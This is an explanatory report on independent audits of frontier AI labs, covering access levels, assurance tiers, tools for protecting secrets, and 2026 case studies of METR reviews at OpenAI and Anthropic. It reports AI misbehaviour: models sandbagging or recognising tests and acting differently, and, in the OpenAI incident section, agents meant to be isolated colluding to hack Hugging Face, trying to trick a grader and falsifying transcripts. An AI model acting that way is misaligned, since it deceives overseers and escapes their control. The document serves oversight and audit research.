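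These kinds of access can be ranked only roughly. An auditor of incident response may need hundreds of internal messages and no activations, while one who studies deception may need activations and no messages. Time also matters, since an auditor with full white-box access for four days may learn less than one with ordinary access for two months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

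Apollo and AVERI propose that outside evaluators should get whatever kinds of access the lab's own evaluators used, unless the lab can show that outsiders don't need it. A lab could hardly argue that access its own staff had is technically impossible. But the rule would reward a lab for never examining its model's activations, since it wouldn't have to give outsiders access to them.

### Four levels of assurance

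Brundage and colleagues tie each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to a depth of access. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and has to take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, its raw reasoning, some internal documents | Most of what the lab says | In three weeks, the auditor found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
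| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, safety cases, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the lab is not actively deceiving anyone | The auditor reproduced the lab's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The lab hid no training run above an agreed size |
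| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware | Nobody has a way of cheating that the designers of the checks never imagined | The lab kept to agreed limits, even allowing for a determined effort to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit can catch glaring gaps in a lab's safeguards, and an AAL-2 audit can also catch sloppiness or a lab that publishes only its favourable test results. Neither would reliably detect a model the lab kept secret. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and it requires that someone other than the lab pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for treaties, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

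Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. That group could be defined as labs that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the best available at the time. Both levels rely on the large assumption that the lab is basically honest, and the recommendations seem to reflect what auditors can do now more than what the risks require. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

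By a loose estimate, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. Even the highest figure is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

The levels grade the whole audit, not just the access. Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale with confusingly similar names, AL1 to AL3, that grades only what the evaluator can see. They match it to the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. AL1, with black-box access and little information, might suit a minor update, while AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. The meaning of "black-box" also varies. AAL-1 includes the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which Casper and colleagues count as grey-box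 access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw rather than rely on a label.

By the end of 2026, METR's employee-like access at Anthropic was probably closest to AAL-2. Transluce's six-week access at OpenAI looks more like AAL-1, although its team works on-site and can read raw reasoning.

### What labs fear from deeper access

The most frightening risk is that someone steals the model's weights through an auditor. It is also one of the easier risks to guard against, because auditors rarely need a copy of the weights. The lab can keep them on its own machines and let the auditor run tests there. Each new account or laptop still gives a thief another way in.

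Trade secrets are harder to protect. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of lines of reasoning that a rival could use to train a copy, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as an improvement to the training algorithm. A lab can protect the first kind by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but an auditor who learns the second kind will still know it after the audit. A secret may also be evidence for an auditor's findings. If a new training method makes models more likely to deceive people, an auditor can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026) that this overlap between secrets and evidence leads to arguments and redactions.

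To check how well a lab catches misuse, an auditor might have to read customers' conversations about their illnesses or a company's unreleased software, which privacy law or the lab's contracts may forbid. Removing names helps, but other details in a conversation can still identify someone. The lab could let the auditor choose a random sample, have a small vetted team read it on the lab's machines, and allow only counts and short summaries to leave.

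A lab's lawyers may also object to showing an auditor their confidential communications with the lab. American law protects these communications, but a company that voluntarily shows them to an outsider usually loses the protection, and an opponent in a lawsuit can then demand them. If lawyers investigated a serious incident, they may withhold the best account of what went wrong from the auditor. A related protection, for material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, is harder to lose. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost it by showing documents to its financial auditor, Deloitte, but it is unclear whether courts would treat an AI auditor the same way. The protection for communications doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so an auditor can ask for the server logs and an interview with the engineers instead of the lawyers' memo.

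The last worry is that auditors who work for several rivals could carry proprietary information between them. Anthropic and OpenAI feared this about embedded evaluators, according to Reuters, and one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Applying this rule to whole organisations could leave some labs without a competent auditor, because there are so few. It would also lose one of the advantages of outside auditors, who can apply what they learn about testing at one lab to the next. Applying it only to individuals would do much less harm. Casper and colleagues add that a lab's own employees may be a bigger risk, since labs regularly try to recruit researchers from one another.

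None of these objections justifies refusing all access. Outsiders have used ordinary queries to public chatbots to recover training data and train imitation models, and labs accept that risk because they want customers. Labs are entitled to ask for stronger protection when they show auditors more sensitive material.

### Ways to show evidence without giving it away

The best-tested way to protect secrets during an audit is to have the auditor examine them on site. Nuclear inspectors work this way, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. A lab can keep its most sensitive documents in a secure room and give auditors lab-controlled laptops. Transluce accepted similar terms for its OpenAI pilot. OpenAI approves each member of the team and supplies devices and a workspace, though Transluce can use some of its own tools.

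On-site auditors depend on the lab for the material they examine, and they have little privacy. Labs have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, whereas Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the lab can't observe or influence the tests. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument about the tests themselves, because a lab that sees the questions can prepare its next model for them. Staff will also probably say less in interviews if another employee sits in. Recording which files the auditors open would catch many leaks without having an employee watch them.

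Through a restricted interface, an auditor sends instructions to read a model's activations or fine-tune it, and the lab's computers carry them out and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access when the auditor can run any process on the model without copying its weights. Simple versions exist, such as fine-tuning services, but a general interface is harder to build because a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of harmless-looking results. The auditor also can't tell from the interface alone whether the model behind it is the one the public uses.

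A lab can run an auditor's tests on its training data itself. Apollo suggests that the auditor could write instructions for an AI grader, and the lab would run the grader over the data and report the scores, so no outsider would see the data. But the auditor would have to trust the lab's scores, and would struggle to improve the instructions without seeing examples of what the grader missed. Apollo therefore suggests that the lab also give the auditor the highest-scoring examples, or start with an old training run whose secrets matter less.

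Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it, and issues a signed record of what ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an auditor could use one to run safety tests on a particular model and prove that nobody changed the results. The auditor would not see the lab's weights and could hide the test questions from the lab. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried such a system on Nvidia chips, but only with small models not in commercial use.

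Computing inside an enclave need not be much slower. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation, though they ran image-recognition networks far smaller than a frontier model. A flaw in the chip could break both the secrecy and the proof, and an auditor who gets a strange result can't look inside the enclave to find out why.

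A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab show mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data it used or requiring the auditor to trust the chip. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a lab could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, that it carried out each step of training on the data it declared, or that the training had some property, such as adding the promised amount of random noise to protect people's privacy. In a scheme called ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys, the lab first commits to its training data and weights by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. An auditor can then request calculations on the data and weights and receive each result with a proof.

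The obstacle to using full cryptographic proofs is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts a full proof at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and frontier models are probably much larger. It proposes a shortcut that takes milliseconds. The lab commits to all the intermediate numbers in a computation, and the auditor asks to see a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of paths would reveal a substitute model, checking 90 random paths would miss it only about 1% of the time. The method relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate numbers, so it would probably be worse at catching a slightly altered copy of a model.

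Even a perfect proof would establish only which computation the lab ran. It couldn't show that the model was safe or rule out other models that the lab never committed to. Proofs are more promising as a supplement to an audit, for example to confirm that the model the auditor studied is the one customers use.

Confidentiality terms are the oldest method and apply alongside all the others. A contract can make an auditor liable for leaks, and a lab can divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. Dividing the work limits what a single dishonest auditor could sell, but it may also stop anyone from noticing that small problems in different departments add up to a serious one. A lead auditor who sees every team's conclusions, but not all their evidence, would partly fix this.

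### An example: checking a claim about internal deployment

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a lab should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. One is that no model made such an attempt during internal deployment. Suppose a lab makes this claim about the past three months.

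The auditor first needs a list of every model in use inside the company and who can use each one. Apollo Research notes that some internal models are open to all staff and others only to a few teams or executives, and that AI systems may start to use other AI systems. The auditor should check the list against records of computing power, because the rest of the audit will skip any model that isn't listed.

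The auditor next examines the logs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab's AI agents ran a million sessions and its monitoring system flagged none of them. The auditor reads 3,000 sessions chosen at random, including the raw reasoning, and finds nothing. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one session in 1,000 contained an attempt, which still allows for almost 1,000 attempts. Reading more sessions would lower that limit, but the auditor could not afford to read enough to rule out attempts entirely.

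Testing the monitor is more useful. Suppose the auditor plants 200 fake attempts in the logs and the monitor catches 180, or 90%. If real attempts are equally easy to catch and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance that it would miss two real attempts is 1%. So if the monitor flags no real attempts, that is fairly good evidence that there were few or none. The evidence is weaker if real attempts are subtler than the fakes or share a feature the monitor can't detect, so the auditor needs to know how the monitor works and design the fakes accordingly. The auditor also has to check that the monitor covered all million sessions.

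Staff may have dismissed some of the monitor's alerts as false alarms, so the auditor should also pick some old alerts, read the messages staff sent about each one, and ask them why they closed it. For a suspicious session, the auditor would also want to rerun the same version of the model, which is possible only if the lab kept it. Almost none of this requires access to the weights. Afterwards, an honest auditor would probably replace "never" with a statement of which systems the monitor covered, how often it caught the planted attempts, and what nobody could check.

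Outsiders have had some of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their best internal models and told it how they monitored AI inside the company. The only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was much narrower. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

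OpenAI's pilot with Apollo was meant to examine internal deployment as well as training. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and the two sides were still negotiating. If Meinke's description is right and the terms don't change, Apollo may learn whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it couldn't check what OpenAI's models did once staff started using them.

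## What is the lab measured against, and can an auditor detect a failure?

A lab can pass a compliance audit by promising very little. An adequacy assessment avoids this problem, but the assessor has to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and no profession has agreed on an answer. Both methods rely on tests that can miss some of a model's capabilities. An auditor with good access can probably catch broken rules, missing records and weak monitoring, but nobody can yet reliably certify that a frontier model is safe.

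### Keeping a weak promise perfectly

Suppose a lab promises in its safety framework to give each model a 200-question quiz on dangerous biology before public release, and to add stronger safeguards if the model scores above 90%. The lab gives every model the quiz, keeps good records, and releases its newest model after it scores 84%. A compliance auditor reads the records, perhaps runs the quiz again, and finds no violation.

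An adequacy assessor would ask whether the promise protects anyone. The quiz may test textbook knowledge, but a would-be attacker mostly lacks practical help. If human specialists average 70%, a 90% threshold is hard to defend. The lab's staff may also have used the model for months before anyone gave it the quiz. So the lab could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment on the same evidence.

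Compliance audits are still useful because labs sometimes break their promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

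But a compliance audit can reward vagueness. A lab that promises that outside experts will review its tests 30 days before every release breaks its promise if they once finish 28 days before. A lab that promises to consult experts "where appropriate" can consult nobody and pass. Homewood and colleagues give examples of commitments that would be hard to audit. OpenAI's first framework called its risk thresholds "speculative", and Google DeepMind's said that its security measures would probably "evolve substantially".

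They recommend replacing vague wording with if-then commitments, which state what will trigger an action and what the lab will then do. They also suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check. If the public report included that list, labs would have much less reason to be vague, since a lab that complied with 12 commitments but had 20 others that could not be tested would not appear to have passed. A lab that expects an audit could still weaken its framework beforehand, so the auditor should compare the current version with earlier ones.

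Some frameworks also define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Under such a rule, a lab might drop a safeguard after a rival releases a similar model without it. An auditor would have to find the lab compliant even if the danger to the public had grown.

### How much risk is acceptable?

An adequacy assessor needs a standard to compare the risk with. Aircraft designers have a target that any given catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of data on how parts fail. AI has no agreed target and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

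Even if auditors could estimate the risk exactly, they might disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose each of five labs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is then about 5%, even though the risk from one lab in one year may sound tolerable. Whether the benefits of AI justify this is a political question, and knowing how to test models doesn't qualify anyone to decide it for everybody else.

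Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing law, which mostly requires labs to have a policy of some kind. They mention a proposal that governments set the maximum level of risk and private bodies work out how to stay below it. This seems sensible, though governments would still need someone to measure the risk.

Until then, adequacy assessments will be most useful for identifying labs that are clearly doing badly. An assessor doesn't need an agreed level of acceptable risk to say that a quiz is a poor test of whether a model can give practical help, or that one lab guards its weights much less carefully than the others. But comparing labs can't reveal a weakness they all share.

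### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools but sets no pass mark. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Under the city's law, an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

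For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and the legally required notices to job applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell whether about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit.

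*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why the students found nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided it was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, posted its documents somewhere obscure, or kept an audit private to avoid legal trouble. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

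Keeping a bad result private could cost an employer less than publishing it. The city can fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much larger case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market would score below that.

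The posted audits were also incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One serious problem was missing data on applicants' sex and race. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejects six women who did not state their sex, the true ratio is 0.79. Yet early news coverage had described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

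According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York City's rules for auditing AI hiring tools left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city then did a poor job of checking the audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the city reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

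Frontier labs would find it harder to escape notice because there are few of them. But a lab could still claim that a particular model was exempt, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A law could reduce this problem by requiring labs to publicly file every claim of exemption, with reasons. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central archive of audits, partly because some employers were overwriting old audits with new ones.

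### Abilities that tests miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An auditor who tries 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while criminals with thousands of accounts could keep trying. They might also write better instructions or give the model better tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit at their lowest assurance level would miss abilities that take real skill to bring out.

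A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes an exercise comparing ten detection methods, and warns that undetected sandbagging could lead to wrong safety assessments.

It is hard to run a test that a model can't recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. In a random pair with one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

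These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't show that models think about this unprompted or act on it, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed o3's thoughts about being tested, the model misbehaved more often. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

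Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did, which makes the effect harder to detect.

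A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation is fake and nobody will get hurt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any opinion on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested. Declining was probably right, and more useful to readers than a pass would have been.

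Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, wants auditors to examine what models do when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Auditors probably need both records of real use, which show how a model behaves when the consequences are real, and tests, which can create dangerous situations that have not yet arisen.

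### The Volkswagen problem

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls up for the test and down on the road. Honest, competent laboratories tested the cars and passed them, and the deception was discovered only after researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting safety evaluations from deception in *Scaling Laws*. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that sandbagging, gaming benchmarks and several other AI problems share the structure of Volkswagen's defeat device, including a part that detects the test and a hidden change in behaviour.

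The comparison with Volkswagen is useful, but people there designed the deception. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the lab intending it. The lab's staff could then honestly deny having cheated, and an auditor who looked only for dishonest staff would miss the problem.

Labs can also tune for a test without hiding anything inside the model. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for conversation in a popular chatbot ranking, and released a different version to the public. Meta disclosed this in small print, but many readers of the ranking would not have known. A lab could likewise submit a specially tuned version for a safety test. It could also train the model on questions like the auditor's until it answered those correctly, without making it any safer elsewhere.

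Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors keep their questions private and that labs promise not to keep the questions or train on them without permission. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive text in the test material, so that a model that later reproduces the text reveals that the lab trained on it. From their second assurance level up, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

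Examining logs of real use is the AI equivalent of testing a car on the road. Anyone with the right equipment can test a car, but only the lab has the logs, so an auditor who suspects this kind of cheating depends on the lab for the best evidence of it.

### Too many releases and too few auditors

Because a lab can change a model's filters or tools soon after an audit, Brundage and colleagues recommend checking some parts of a lab more often than others. Slow-moving matters, such as who can stop a release, should be checked once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents should trigger extra reviews, and software should continuously monitor the public service. But nobody has agreed how large a change should invalidate an earlier finding. An auditor would never finish if every change counted, but if only a new model counted, a lab could weaken its filters and the finding would still stand.

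Research on testing also lags behind new models. Li and colleagues published their benchmark in September 2026, and the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.4. Apollo was testing GPT-6 Astra that same month. An auditor may therefore have to judge a new model using methods that nobody has tried on a similar one.

No one seems to have counted the people qualified to do this work. Suppose that five labs each release a major model every three months, and that each release needs six auditors for two months. Those 20 audits a year would need 20 full-time auditors, and monthly releases would need 60. These are small numbers for such a rich industry, but METR has only about 35 employees, who also do other work, and the labs compete for the same specialists.

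The range of skills an audit requires is a bigger obstacle than the number of people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm in 2025, and none was strong in everything.

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect secrets |
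|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Consultants | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security auditors | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the evaluators have gained experience since. An accounting firm could team up with an evaluator, which would cover most of the gaps. But each might assume the other had checked something, so one of them should take responsibility for the whole report.

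Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, to do some of the work. They also worry that small auditors will avoid the riskiest labs for fear of lawsuits, such as one from a lab whose share price falls after a critical report. More money would probably ease the shortage within a few years, but it can't quickly produce people with long experience auditing frontier models, because hardly anyone has had the chance to get it.

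### Is a weak audit better than none?

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A lab could point to a favourable report when customers ask questions or legislators propose stricter rules. If the auditor missed something serious, the public might be worse off than if there had been no audit and everyone knew it.

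The earlier example of strict and friendly auditors shows when this would happen. Suppose a hospital starts out 50% sure that a lab is safe and will buy its model only if it becomes at least 80% sure. A pass from the friendly auditor should raise that to only 61%, so a hospital that understands the audit still won't buy. A hospital that mistakes the auditor for a strict one will be 83% sure and buy, even though the lab has a 39% chance of being unsafe. The weak audit does harm here only because the hospital misunderstands it.

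People misunderstand audits, as the coverage of New York's law suggests, but that is mainly a reason to write clearer reports. Brundage and colleagues think that even an audit lasting a few weeks is worth more than a lab's self-assessment, if the report states its level of assurance and lists what the auditor didn't examine and why. Readers would also need to know how good the auditor's methods are. METR, for example, has said it is not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk at Anthropic.

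A limited audit with a clear scope therefore seems better than none. It can find faults, and readers who know its scope can give its reassurance less weight. The objection is much stronger when an audit brings a reward that doesn't depend on its quality, such as a contract or protection from lawsuits. A lab that can get the reward with a three-week review of its paperwork has little reason to accept a more thorough audit.

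## What happened when outside reviewers were let in?

Outside reviewers who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 found weak points in the labs' monitoring, caught a mistake in a risk report and published some unflattering conclusions. But the labs could limit what reviewers studied and how much evidence the public saw, and no reviewer is known to have had the power to delay a model. It is hard to tell how often labs fix the problems outsiders find. A Harvard study found few cases in which a lab had publicly documented a fix.

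METR did most of the outside reviews. None was a full audit, partly because there was no agreed standard to judge the labs against, but these reviews are the closest anyone has come to one.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should try to answer after such an incident. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they hid what they were doing and whether they worked together. Six resemble questions on METR's list. The other, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

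Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, so they had six days in all.

The extra visits made a large difference. At first the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that can miss agents that left unusual signs. For the third visit OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from agents that had used the main message board where they planned the attack. The team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one, which helped convince the team that it had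 the vast majority of the relevant activity. Because OpenAI had also supplied the messages, the check could not rule out dishonesty by the lab, but it would probably have exposed careless selection.

On the third visit, the team also learned that a word which kept appearing in the messages was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it referred to a phase of the agents' project.

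METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated grader marked their test, so that they could trick it. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor from Redwood, added in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

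To read every transcript, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many were millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as significantly less reliable than human researchers and difficult to check. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, though that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked both its own researchers and the investigators from using the main model involved.

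The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Brundage and colleagues expected an entire audit at their lowest level of assurance to cost about that much, so an auditor that had to pay for the computing itself might not be able to afford to investigate an incident this large.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded its agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI addressed some of these subjects in its own report, which disclosed that the company did not know about the breach until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report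 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting this. But METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so the public must rely on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents, even though the account of what they did is partly independent.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to the company had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that the public report mentions any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

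More troublingly, METR admits in a footnote that its staff knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. An accountant who wrote this about a client would alarm investors, though one with the same worry might well not mention it.

### Checking Anthropic's risk reports

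Anthropic publishes risk reports that state how dangerous it thinks its models are and give its evidence. METR has reviewed several of them. Much like a referee for a scientific journal, METR checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This takes less access than an investigation, but the reviewer mostly judges an argument that the lab chose to make. In its first such review, in October 2025, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a lab trying to game the review.

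In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

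METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. So Anthropic had reached the right answer but hadn't adequately supported it, a finding that would have been hard to express in a review that allowed only "pass" or "fail".

Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. Publishing both reviews seems a good practice, because a lab that corrects its mistakes before anyone else sees them looks more careful than it was.

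METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September was much less extensive. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests, in which it could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic included the result in its system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model.

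The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of its safeguards or training. That is not very reassuring, since the models keep getting more capable.

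The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read the public report carefully would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. This is perhaps the clearest case so far of a reviewer learning something from private access that outsiders could not have worked out.

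### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent its longest stay inside a lab studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, a lab's models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did as much work as two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The access included data on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing each kind of training uses, unreleased models' benchmark scores and the company's forecasts for a future model.

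METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence on whether progress has sped up is an index that combines benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A sceptic with only this evidence could reasonably think that progress had barely sped up.

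METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

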